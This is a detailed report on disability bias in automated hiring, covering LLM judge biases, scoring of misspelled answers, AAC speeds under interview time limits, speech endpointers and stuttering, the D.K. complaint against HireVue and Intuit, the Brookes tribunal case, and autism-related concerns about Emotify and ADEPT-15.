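Far more research exists on the use of LLMs to judge other models' answers. AI developers do this routinely, often by showing a model two answers and asking it to pick the better one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure biases in these judges. The researchers started with pairs of AI-written answers in which people had preferred one. To test for biases of style, they added an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as extra length or a more assertive tone, to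 the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts flipped.

The figures below are the percentages of correct verdicts that flipped, for six of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | Emotional tone | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 35.3 | 22.3 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
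| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.2 | 68.4 | 51.4 | 42.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before giving a verdict protects a judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all reason this way, but Kimi-K2-Instruct does not, and it did about as well. It is a large and fairly recent model, so size or better training could explain much of the improvement.

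Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, did worst of all. A vendor that trains a cheap model to score interviews could end up with a similarly poor judge and might not notice, because ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of bias. Two of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were right on about 83% of unaltered pairs, but irrelevant features flipped 11% of one's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. A vendor that reports only how often its software agrees with human raters would miss that difference.

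Judges have not clearly improved since 2024. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran similar tests on five current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is sent twice. After that correction, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

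The length bias seems to have changed direction. All five current judges showed a bias when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, and none did when they padded the worse one, so padding now tends to count against an answer. Two other studies also suggest that judges no longer favour answers for being long. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges showed a length effect, but it was roughly a tenth the size found in studies of 2023-era models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues had judges score one answer at a time, which is closer to how an interview scorer works. Padding lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10, while a factual error lowered it to 4.00.

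This is mostly good for AAC users, whose answers are often short because each word takes effort. It could hurt someone with aphasia who talks around a word he can't find, or an autistic applicant who gives the whole history of a project before coming to the point. But the padding in these tests adds nothing to the answer, and relevant background may score better.

Employers may choose weaker scorers to save money. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, which would appeal to a firm with 10,000 applicants, but they were also more biased. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, worse than chance.

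### Spelling

Some LLM scorers tolerate untidy writing. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer for a situational judgement test, in which students read or watch a scenario, such as a quarrel between two project leaders, and write what they would do. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration and problem-solving, not spelling or grammar. Walsh and Ivan randomly swapped, deleted or inserted letters in 545 real answers and scored them again on the same 1–5 scale.

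| Characters changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

At a character error rate of 30%, which turned the phrase "spelling errors" into "speloiVg errgprs", the average score fell by 0.13 points. At 5%, around the rate of someone who gets one letter wrong in every fourth word, it fell by 0.05 points. On this evidence, poor spelling would barely lower a student's score.

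Simple sentences also lower scores only slightly. Walsh and Ivan had an LLM rewrite the answers at different reading levels while keeping their meaning. Answers rewritten for roughly a third-grade reader averaged 2.89, and those for a first-year university student averaged 3.22. They reasonably call the differences negligible for texts up to about six school grades apart. The gap across the full range is a third of a point, and some of it may be due to length, since the simplest versions were also the shortest.

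When Walsh and Ivan matched answers to the wrong questions, the average mark fell to 2.38 if the two questions tested the same skill and to 1.69 if they tested different ones. The scorer's marks therefore depended on what the students wrote and fairly little on how they wrote it, which is what a disabled applicant would want. Style may affect human markers more. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which raters' marks differed a lot between texts with and without spelling errors, so a dyslexic student might well do better with this software than with a person.

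The design of the scorer probably explains much of the result. The LLM only checks for specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving the disagreement, and a simple statistical formula turns these into a score. Jadhav and colleagues' models had to give one overall mark for an essay, which leaves much more room for a general impression.

One reason for caution is that both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. Another is that they studied only one system, built on recent GPT-5 models. They describe random errors as the worst case because human mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn. That is mostly right, but people also misspell words in ways that produce other words, such as "defiantly" for "definitely", which changes the meaning.

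### Why children's spelling may be different

Hardy (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a meta-analysis of 890 results on how closely LLMs agree with human markers when scoring schoolchildren's short answers. How hard a question was for people to mark did not predict how well LLMs would mark it, and some of the questions that people found easiest were the hardest for LLMs. GPT-type models, which learn by predicting the next word, agreed with human markers substantially less than models that learn to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it.

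Hardy also warns about phonetic spelling. LLMs process text in tokens, chunks of letters that were common in the training data. A common word such as "finally" may be a single token, while "finnaly" breaks into fragments that rarely occur together. A teacher can read the child's word aloud and understand it at once, but a model cannot use the sound. Hardy bases this warning on how the models work, and the 890 results do not measure the effect of spelling.

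In an example from the same paper, ChatGPT scored a third-grader's story that contained misspellings such as "finnaly" and "exited" for "excited". Its feedback listed the errors under spelling, and then gave the same errors as the reason that the story lacked clarity and coherence. The child in effect lost credit for them twice. (Hardy ran the example to test for racial bias, and ChatGPT gave the story 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the child as White and 0 when it said Black.)

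The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Walsh and Ivan measured how much a score changes when the spelling changes, while Hardy measured how often a scorer agrees with people. A scorer could ignore spelling and still disagree with teachers about what counts as a good answer.

The tasks also differ widely. Walsh and Ivan's students wrote about 54 words on how to handle a situation, which gave the scorer several chances to find a relevant idea. In a child's science answer, a single unreadable word can lose the mark. The rubrics differ too, since one covers broad behaviours and the other covers particular facts or readings of a text. Many of the results in the meta-analysis come from older models, and Walsh and Ivan say that their findings may not hold for less capable ones.

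Walsh and Ivan's result is the better guide when a recent model with a well-designed rubric scores the answers of an adult applicant with dyslexia. A teacher who pastes a ten-year-old's answer into whatever chatbot is available has much less reason for confidence.

### Tests on disabled people's own writing

Few studies directly test how language models score disabled people's writing. The experiments above all use writing by the general population, AI-generated text or errors that researchers invented. Walsh and Ivan's sample probably included some students with dyslexia or ADHD, but the background details they report are English proficiency, gender and race, not disability.

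The most relevant study, *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016), predates LLMs. It compared human and machine marks for essays from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, including essays by writers with learning disabilities, ADHD or both. The groups differed on average in essay length and number of spelling errors, but people and software gave similar average scores in every group. This does not show that either was right, because both could have taken off marks for spelling, though some of those deductions might be legitimate in a writing test.

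Researchers lack the basic description of autistic writing that they would need to build a matched-pair test. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), most studies of autistic language deal with children, speech and diagnosis, and very few describe how autistic adults write. Work on grading tends to leave disability for later. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions only in its list of future work that some disabled pupils have special grading criteria, which automated graders must take into account.

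Disfluent speech has had slightly more attention. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tests how well speech-capable LLMs handle synthetic speech with added repetitions, fillers and pauses. It does not cover interview scoring, so it can't show whether the tax preparer would lose marks.

The non-native phrasing that Jadhav and colleagues used is the nearest stand-in for the writing of Deaf people who use English as a second language, though the errors differ. Their results suggest a penalty on essay-like questions with older models and little or none on factual questions. For AAC users, the rubric is probably a bigger risk than length bias. The scale that Kharchenko and colleagues used requires "many good examples" for a 4, and someone who composes a few words a minute may have time to write only one.

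The closest evidence on stuttering is a side experiment in which Walsh and Ivan pasted a second copy of each answer after the first, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. People who stutter don't repeat whole answers, so this result suggests only that repetition may lower scores. A proper test would be easy to run, because Toyin and colleagues' recordings of people who stutter already come with both verbatim transcripts and transcripts of the intended words. An LLM could score both versions of the same answer, and any difference between the scores would be the effect of the stutter.

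## Time limits, captions and assistive technology in automated interviews

Some applicants lose out before their answers are transcribed or scored, because they can't hear the question, can't finish answering before the timer runs out, or can't operate the page. Better scoring software would not help them, because their answers would still be incomplete or missing.

### How much fits into two minutes

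Some AAC users select letters, words or symbols directly, with a finger or by looking at them while a camera tracks their eyes. Those who can't point may use scanning, in which a highlight moves across the options and the person presses a switch when it reaches the right one. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a review of these tools, gives typical speeds for each method. The table shows how long a two-minute answer would be at those speeds.

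| Method | Words per minute | Words in two minutes | Time needed for 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 125–185 | 250–370 | Up to 2 minutes |
| Scanning with a switch | About 2 | About 4 | About 2 hours |
| Direct selection, including eye gaze | 8–10 | 16–20 | 25–31 minutes |
| AAC with word prediction and abbreviations | 12–18 | 24–36 | 14–21 minutes |
| Implanted brain interface (research only) | 62–78 | 124–156 | 3–4 minutes |

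The last row comes from two studies described in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. The faster system could produce only 1,024 different words.

Suppose an interviewee has two minutes to explain how to deal with an employee who keeps arriving late. At ten words a minute, an AAC user could answer, "I'd ask privately why she's late, check for a pattern, agree a start time, and follow up in a week." That is a good answer, and it uses all 20 words available. An AAC user who selects by scanning would get as far as "I'd ask her why". A fluent speaker has time to give the full answer and then describe an occasion when it worked, which some interview rubrics reward.

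These word counts are for an AAC user who starts composing as soon as the question ends and makes no mistakes. However, some platforms give applicants time to prepare before recording starts, when she could type.

The speeds for AAC are probably rather old. *Telling tales*, another review, gives the same speeds but takes them from earlier studies, so it may not be independent confirmation. Newer research suggests that the gap is still large. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) reports that typing by eye gaze is usually slower than ten words a minute. In the study, two people with ALS typed 29% to 60% faster with a keyboard that used an LLM to predict text. Starting from ten words a minute, that would allow 26 to 32 words in two minutes.

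Extra time is the most common adjustment, but the usual amounts would help the eye-gaze typist little. Doubling the limit would let her type 40 words, and she would need about 25 minutes to match a slow speaker's two-minute answer. Sending her the questions in advance would help much more. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note in *It's Complicated* that some AAC users already prepare scripts for social situations. An employer worried about giving her an advantage could send the questions to every applicant, unless the job requires quick thinking.

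Frisch and colleagues warn that listeners may wrongly believe that the AI in text prediction controls what an AAC user is saying. An employer that forbids AI help in interviews would need to decide in advance that predictive keyboards are allowed. Otherwise, an honest applicant might switch hers off and lose perhaps a third of her speed.

### Deciding when someone has finished

In a recorded interview, the applicant or the timer usually ends the answer. An agentic assessor that holds a spoken conversation instead uses an endpointer, or end-of-turn detector, to identify when the applicant has finished.

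Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, measured how often an Apple endpointer cut off people who stutter. The software continually estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, using cues such as the length of the silence and whether the last word sounds like an ending, and stops listening when the estimate passes a threshold. At the standard setting, it cuts off about 3% of phrases from the general population.

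The researchers, who all worked at Apple, tested the system on phrases recorded by 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. It cut off 23.8% of the phrases, and for seven of the speakers it cut off more than half. People who blocked more often were cut off more often. The researchers then used recordings from another 50 people who stutter to set three new thresholds that made the system wait longer before cutting a speaker off.

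| Threshold set for | Phrases cut off | Median wait after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stuttering | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Moderate stuttering | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stuttering | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Changing one setting therefore removed most of the problem but added a delay of a second or two. Most applicants would probably accept that wait in an interview, although *Telling tales* reports that a silence of more than three seconds between people is awkward and that even half a second can disrupt the flow. An employer could also offer the longer setting only to applicants who want it.

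Letting candidates hold down a button while they speak may work better still. Lea and colleagues also surveyed 61 people who stutter. All 27 who had a device with such a button found it useful, and some said it made them feel less rushed. One participant said that being cut off by a smart speaker made them hurry, "which makes my speech worse". An interruption in an interview could therefore harm the candidate's next answer too.

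These figures are a rough guide to what would happen in an interview. Participants made the recordings in 2020 and 2021, and half the phrases had six words or fewer. Interview answers are much longer, so speakers have many more chances to block, though a vendor could design its system to wait longer than a smart speaker does.

*TurnBench* (2026) compared several newer endpointers and found that those relying on sound alone were too quick to decide that a speaker had finished, while those that also used the words did better. OpenAI offers both kinds, and they differed sharply in how often they ended a turn too early. A vendor using OpenAI's sound-only kind might therefore cut off far fewer people by switching to the other.

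Using the words to judge whether a speaker has finished should help the tax preparer, because "she can exclude the gain if she" is obviously unfinished. It would probably help less with someone with aphasia, whose sentences may often stop short, or with an autistic applicant who completes a sentence and then thinks for five seconds before starting the next.

The sound-based OpenAI option also treated nearly half of listeners' small noises, such as "mm-hm", as attempts to interrupt. An applicant's involuntary sounds might therefore stop the interviewer halfway through a question.

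Voice agents interrupt fluent speakers too. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes agents, including some built on recent language models, that start talking while a person is still speaking. But Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that these errors mainly affect certain groups, because designers assume the pause lengths of typical adult conversation. They add that the errors can disadvantage a speaker even if the software would have recognised every word.

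None of the thresholds in the table would work for someone who types with her eyes and needs about a minute of silence to compose ten words. An assessor that interviews aloud would have to let her type her answers into a box, or wait until she signals that she has finished.

### Taking in the question and using the page

Many automated interviews play a recording of someone reading the questions aloud. Unless the platform also shows the words, a Deaf applicant has to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which make mistakes with the specialist vocabulary an interviewer is likely to use. The employer could easily fix this by showing the questions as text, since it knows the wording in advance.

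Blind applicants may use a screen reader, software that reads aloud the text on a page and the names of its buttons. If the designer hasn't labelled the record button, applicants can't use the screen reader to find it. If the timer starts when the question appears, they also lose time while the software reads the question aloud.

HireVue, a large American provider of video interviews, says it measures its platform against version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites. This doesn't guarantee that every employer's interview meets the standard. The help pages of another vendor, interviewstream, list captions, keyboard navigation, screen-reader support and extra time as features that applicants may have, depending on how the employer has set up the interview. The same product could therefore work well for a Deaf applicant at one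 company and badly at another.

Speech recognition software can't transcribe sign language. HireVue says that some of its customers show questions in sign language and let candidates sign their answers, but only in video interviews that the software does not score. This may suit the applicant, since a person has to watch her answers, but the employer then has to compare her fairly with people who have scores. An interpreter could instead speak the answers into the microphone, but the software would then score the interpreter's English.

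### Asking for an adjustment

The first page of a HireVue interview can include a link for requesting extra time, but employers can switch this off and follow their own procedure. HireVue's *ADA Compliance Steps* tell applicants to contact the hiring company about any other accommodation. HireVue argues that disabilities vary too much for an automated solution and that a person should decide what each candidate needs. That is reasonable, but it means an applicant who needs captions has to tell the employer about her disability before the interview begins.

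Requesting an accommodation can be slow. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, uses HireVue for some vacancies. Its *HireVue Applicant Reasonable Accommodations Process* requires applicants to email the agency, wait for a reply, and then send a request form with a medical form or other evidence from a qualified professional. CISA must approve the request before the applicant starts the interview. A person who stutters but hasn't seen a speech therapist since school may have no recent paperwork, and might decide to do the interview under the standard time limit.

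Other US federal hiring tests require much less of applicants. *Reasonable Accommodation for USA Hire Assessments*, from the federal government's personnel office (OPM), explains that the video portions have captions for anyone who wants them, and that applicants taking a test at home may use a screen reader or a human reader without asking. An applicant who needs only captions does not have to disclose anything.

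### The D.K. complaint

The best-known complaint about an automated interview involves many of these problems. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed it on 19 March 2025 for a woman identified as D.K. They accuse HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, of discrimination under the ADA, federal race discrimination law and Colorado law. The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

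The following account comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which presents D.K.'s side. She is Deaf and Pawnee, and she communicates in American Sign Language and in English with a deaf accent. In late 2019 she began working tax seasons at Intuit as an associate helping TurboTax customers. Customers rated her well, and she received a bonus every year.

Intuit used software to check how closely associates followed their scripts on calls. One associate scored lower on this measure than on her others, and after a meeting with her manager she learned that the software was mishearing her. Her supervisors said they could do nothing to make the measure more accurate, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

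In 2021, Intuit promoted her to Tax Expert Lead, a role supporting a team of about 400 associates. In 2023, she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it but did not get back to her.

Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to Seasonal Manager. On 21 June 2024, Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview with timed questions. According to the invitation, the timing would test her "ability to find the correct answer under a time constraint". The invitation included an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations.

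She asked for live captions typed by a trained person, a service known as CART. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but there was no such option when she started the interview. She used Google Chrome's automatic captions instead, which made mistakes, especially with complicated words.

The assessment took her about three hours and included about a dozen video questions. Only a few tested her knowledge of tax law. Most were open questions about management situations, such as an employee who arrives late, and wording seems to affect an LLM's score most on open questions.

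On 13 August 2024, D.K. received an automated rejection. On 25 September, she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers", project confidence and "practice active listening". She later called the advice about active listening "deeply offensive" in an account published by the ACLU of Florida.

#### The alleged scoring system

D.K.'s lawyers allege that HireVue's software can use speech recognition to turn recorded interview answers into text, which a second AI model then interprets. They say a scoring system uses that model's output to rate the applicant on various job skills.

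The lawyers argue that the first stage is likely to mishear deaf applicants, citing the study by Zhao and colleagues, in which software got about half of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers' words wrong. That average may overstate the risk for D.K., because the error rate was under 10% for the most intelligible speakers and customers apparently had little trouble understanding her on the phone. But the software that monitored her calls seems to have misheard her often enough to lower her score.

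It is unclear whether any of this happened in D.K.'s interview. The *Complaint of Discrimination* describes what HireVue's platform can do, and D.K. believed the feedback was automatic because of its return address and generic wording. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade publication HR Dive that the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." An Intuit spokesperson called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

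| Allegation | Basis | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| Call-monitoring software misheard her and lowered a score | D.K.'s account of a meeting with her manager | Intuit's general denial |
| Intuit did not provide human captioning | D.K.'s account of her request and Intuit's reply | Intuit says it accommodates all candidates |
| She could not turn on subtitles in the interview | D.K.'s account | General denials from both companies |
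| Feedback told her to "practice active listening" | Quotations from the email in the complaint | No specific response in HR Dive |
| AI transcribed and scored her answers | Inference from HireVue's products and the wording of the email | HireVue denies it |

The filing and the companies' replies are public, but no court or agency has published findings on the allegations. If HireVue is right that a person judged the interview, the case is not evidence about automated scoring. D.K. refers to "the people interpreting the HireVue results", so she seems to accept that people were involved at some point. The allegations about captions would matter whether software or a manager marked the interview, because an applicant who misses part of a question can give a poor answer and may then look like someone who doesn't listen.

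As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a ruling, settlement or lawsuit over D.K.'s charge. According to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC has closed and stopped pursuing charges that rested only on disparate impact, meaning that a rule applied to everyone excludes one group more than others. That policy should not have ended D.K.'s charge, which also alleges that Intuit failed to accommodate her. Nothing public shows whether the EEOC is still investigating.

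### An earlier case without AI

A British case that, unlike D.K.'s, reached a judgment shows how a test's format alone can disadvantage someone. In 2015, Terri Brookes applied to train as a lawyer with the Government Legal Service, which received several thousand applications a year for about 35 places. The first stage was an online multiple-choice situational judgement test that a computer could mark.

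Brookes has Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now generally treat as part of autism. Before applications opened, she asked to write short answers instead of choosing from a list. The service said it had no alternative format but could allow extra time, although this test had no time limit. She scored 12 out of 22, below the pass mark of 14, which the service set after everyone had taken the test.

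An employment tribunal ruled in her favour in 2016, and the service appealed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment, *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), sets out the evidence on both sides. Her psychiatrist accepted that some autistic people do well on such tests because they think logically. The employer's expert said that the test would put people with Asperger's at a disadvantage, but he had never met her. Only one of the few candidates who had declared that they were autistic had passed.

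The first tribunal admitted that nobody could be certain why she had failed. It decided that her Asperger's was the most likely reason, because she was capable, had worked as a paralegal and had earned a law degree with adjustments, and nobody had suggested another explanation. The appeal judges found nothing wrong with this reasoning.

Both sides agreed that the service was entitled to test whether prospective trainees could make effective decisions. The main dispute was whether that skill could be separated from the multiple-choice format. The service's lawyer argued that it could not, and cited an earlier case, *Lowe v Cabinet Office*, in which a tribunal had accepted a similar argument. In Brookes's case, the tribunal found that her difficulty was with the format, and that she could show the same skill in writing. It also found that the service had refused "on principle rather than on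 practical grounds". It awarded her £860 and recommended an apology and a more flexible approach to testing.

The judgment doesn't mean multiple-choice tests are unfair to autistic people in general. HireVue reports that autistic candidates scored the same as general graduate applicants on one of its game-based assessments. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is evidence against assuming that every autistic applicant needs a different test.

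The service's practical objections were that written answers would cost more, cause logistical problems and require a person to make subjective judgements. Those objections are weaker now, because the software that Walsh and Ivan tested marks short written answers to a situational judgement test, which is very close to what Brookes asked for.

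## Tests of emotion, personality and on-camera behaviour

In the Brookes case, both sides accepted that the employer could test decision-making but disputed the multiple-choice format. Some hiring tests raise a harder problem because the trait they measure overlaps with the features doctors use to define a disability. For example, a face-reading test offered in a different format may still measure a skill that an autistic applicant finds difficult.

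### Emotify and the complaint against Criteria

Criteria Corporation, an American company that sells hiring tests, offers a 20-minute test of emotional intelligence called Emotify. Criteria Corp's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) describes its three parts. In each of the 30 rounds of Matching Faces, the applicant has three seconds to decide whether a word names the emotion on a face. Emotional Ties asks what people would feel in 20 everyday situations, and Emotions in Action asks for the best response in 14 short scenarios, with up to a minute for each. The overall score is a percentile based on thousands of earlier test-takers.

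Criteria infers that someone who quickly recognises an actor's expression will also understand colleagues and customers, and that this understanding makes them better at the job.

On 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California branch filed a complaint about Emotify with the California Civil Rights Department and asked it to investigate. According to the ACLU (2026), Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic applicants. The ACLU also argues that this resemblance probably makes Emotify a medical examination or disability-related inquiry, which federal and California law forbid before a job offer. The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and proctoring.

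These are allegations. The California Civil Rights Department's *Complaint Process* explains that when the department accepts a complaint for investigation, it has not yet decided whether anyone broke the law. Criteria Corp doesn't appear to have replied in public. Its product page, *Emotify*, describes the test as job-relevant and objective, and recommends it for management, sales, customer service and other work that depends on dealing with people.

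Matching Faces is the part of Emotify that most clearly resembles an autism assessment. In those assessments, clinicians often use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which the person interprets emotions from photographs of the area around the eyes. Matching Faces tests much the same skill under a time limit.

### How well autistic people read faces

Most studies find that autistic people recognise emotions in faces less accurately on average than neurotypical people. *Emotion recognition deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis, puts the gap among young people at 1.29 standard deviations, or 0.77 without one study that inflated the figure. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* cites a similar gap of 0.8 from another meta-analysis.

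If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations would put the average autistic person at about the 22nd percentile of the comparison group. An employer that rejected everyone below that group's 30th percentile would reject about 60% of autistic applicants.

A low score would still be very weak evidence that any one person is autistic, even though the test could be a serious barrier to autistic applicants. If 20 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, the same cut-off would reject about 12 of them and 294 other applicants.

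That calculation may overstate Emotify's effect. The 0.77 comes from children and teenagers, and Matching Faces is only one of Emotify's three parts. Results for adults are also more mixed. *Pharmacogenomic-based GWAS Meta-Analyses Coupled with Genetic and Epigenetic Liability Testing*, a genetics paper that reviews some of this research, cites a study in which autistic people were as accurate as others but took longer. If that is the usual pattern, much of the disadvantage comes from the three-second limit, which Criteria could remove. *Moderating effect of autistic traits on the relationship between peripheral visual processing* reports an experiment in which people's scores on an autism questionnaire had no overall effect on how accurately they read faces.

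The difficulty may also come from alexithymia, trouble identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common among autistic people, though many don't have it, and *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites studies suggesting that it accounts for the difference in reading faces. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* found that autistic and non-autistic adults understood emotion concepts equally well once the researchers allowed for alexithymia, but relied on different abilities to recognise emotions. An autistic manager might work out from what a colleague says and does that she is upset, but a test that shows only faces wouldn't measure that ability.

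A blind applicant can't do Matching Faces, and someone who answers with a switch may not be able to respond within three seconds. A dyslexic applicant has to read the word and judge the face in the same three seconds. *It Works Without Words*, which introduces a face-matching test without language, criticises traditional tests of this ability for also measuring language skills. Anxiety doesn't reliably lower scores. *Emotion recognition in generalized anxiety disorder, panic disorder, body dysmorphic disorder*, a systematic review, found some studies in which people with panic disorder or post-traumatic stress did better than the comparison group.

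### What an Emotify score predicts

Criteria has published some evidence that its test measures something real.

| What Criteria compared with the test | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Score on an established test of understanding emotions | More than 3,000 | 0.57 |
| Saying they have a lot of conflict at work | 931 | −0.19 |
| Saying they struggle with stressful events | 931 | −0.12 |
| Saying they are resilient (Emotions in Action only) | 770 | 0.22 |

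The first correlation is reasonably strong. The other three are closer to what an employer cares about, but they are weak. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how much conflict people report, and those self-reports could be wrong.

Managers' opinions are better evidence. In Criteria Corp's *Emotify Helps Companies Hire Well-Rounded Team Players*, managers in South Africa rated 113 employees. Those who scored average or above on Emotify received a mean rating of 5.99, against 4.67 for those who scored lower, which is a big gap. However, Criteria Corp sells the test, and the study doesn't report how many employees were in the lower-scoring group. *It Works Without Words* gives the vendor some outside support by arguing that recognising other people's emotions can matter for job performance and leadership.

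None of this evidence shows whether the score predicts performance equally well for autistic employees. Criteria describes its comparison group as balanced by sex and varied in age and ethnicity, but does not mention disability.

The score is also less precise than a percentile suggests. When 322 people took Emotify twice, about two weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.77. With that much noise, a person whose true ability is exactly average would score between the 32nd and 68th percentiles about two times in three. A bad result can also affect later applications. SafeSelect, an Australian screening service, lets applicants take the test only once in 12 months, and a second employer may receive the existing result, according to SafeSelect's *About the Emotify Assessment*.

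### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires ask applicants to describe themselves. Employers use the answers to estimate traits such as sociability, and use those traits to predict how people will behave at work. The best-documented dispute over these tests involves ADEPT-15, sold by Aon Consulting, part of the professional services group Aon.

ADEPT-15 shows pairs of statements, and the applicant must choose the one they agree with more and indicate how strongly. They can't agree with both or skip the question. An algorithm picks each new pair based on earlier answers. The test scores up to 15 traits, such as "Awareness", "Liveliness" and "Flexibility".

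In May 2024, the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) pairs statements from ADEPT-15 with statements from questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism. In these three pairs, the clinical statements come from the Autism Spectrum Quotient.

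| ADEPT-15 | Autism Spectrum Quotient |
|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels" (judging from the person's face) | "I find it difficult to work out people's intentions" |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | "I find social situations easy" (disagreeing suggests autism) |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" |

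An autistic applicant who had taken the test remembered the first two ADEPT-15 statements, so Aon's wording may differ slightly.

The ACLU also cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which autistic people scored lower on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions. Ten of ADEPT-15's traits derive from those five. People with depression or anxiety also tend to score high on neuroticism and low on conscientiousness. Autistic people and people with depression or anxiety are therefore likely to score differently from others on ADEPT-15, although the complaint contains no ADEPT-15 scores from autistic people.

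The amount of harm depends on how employers use the scores. The ACLU argues that Aon flags people with extreme scores as potential problems, but the passage it quotes from Aon's guide is milder. The guide advises employers to consider extreme scores carefully because they are rare, and warns that people under stress can overuse certain behaviours.

Aon advertised ADEPT-15 as having minimal differences by disability status, but the only step towards this that the ACLU found in 166 pages of technical documentation was a review by outside lawyers, who changed statements with words such as "seeing" or "hearing". Those changes would help blind and Deaf applicants, but not autistic ones. When people took the test twice, two weeks apart, ten of the 15 traits had a correlation between the two scores below 0.7, the minimum that Aon tells employers to look for. The lowest was 0.44, for Awareness, the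 trait closest to the clinical questions. At that correlation, a person of exactly average Awareness would score between about the 23rd and 77th percentiles two times in three.

Aon told Legal Dive that its assessments follow industry best practice and legal guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. In a case study Aon described, candidates who reported a disability passed about as often as those who did not. This result favours Aon, but it covers only people willing to tell an employer about a disability, and it groups all disabilities together. Aon's guide for applicants promised "no possibility of bias", and the ACLU fears this will discourage disabled people from asking for a different process.

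Before the FTC complaint, the ACLU had filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer on behalf of the autistic applicant. An undated note from the law firm Fisher Phillips, *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, lists the FTC complaint as pending. The status of the EEOC charges is less clear because, according to Seyfarth, the agency has a policy of closing charges that rest only on disparate impact.

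### Consistency and relevance to the job

A test that marks everyone identically can still put the same group at a disadvantage every time. Vendors argue that their tests give every applicant the same task and the same marking, measure what the job needs, and are more consistent than human interviewers. The first claim is largely right. Emotify does not take an applicant's handshake or accent into account, and an interviewer who dislikes silence may be a worse judge of an autistic applicant than either test.

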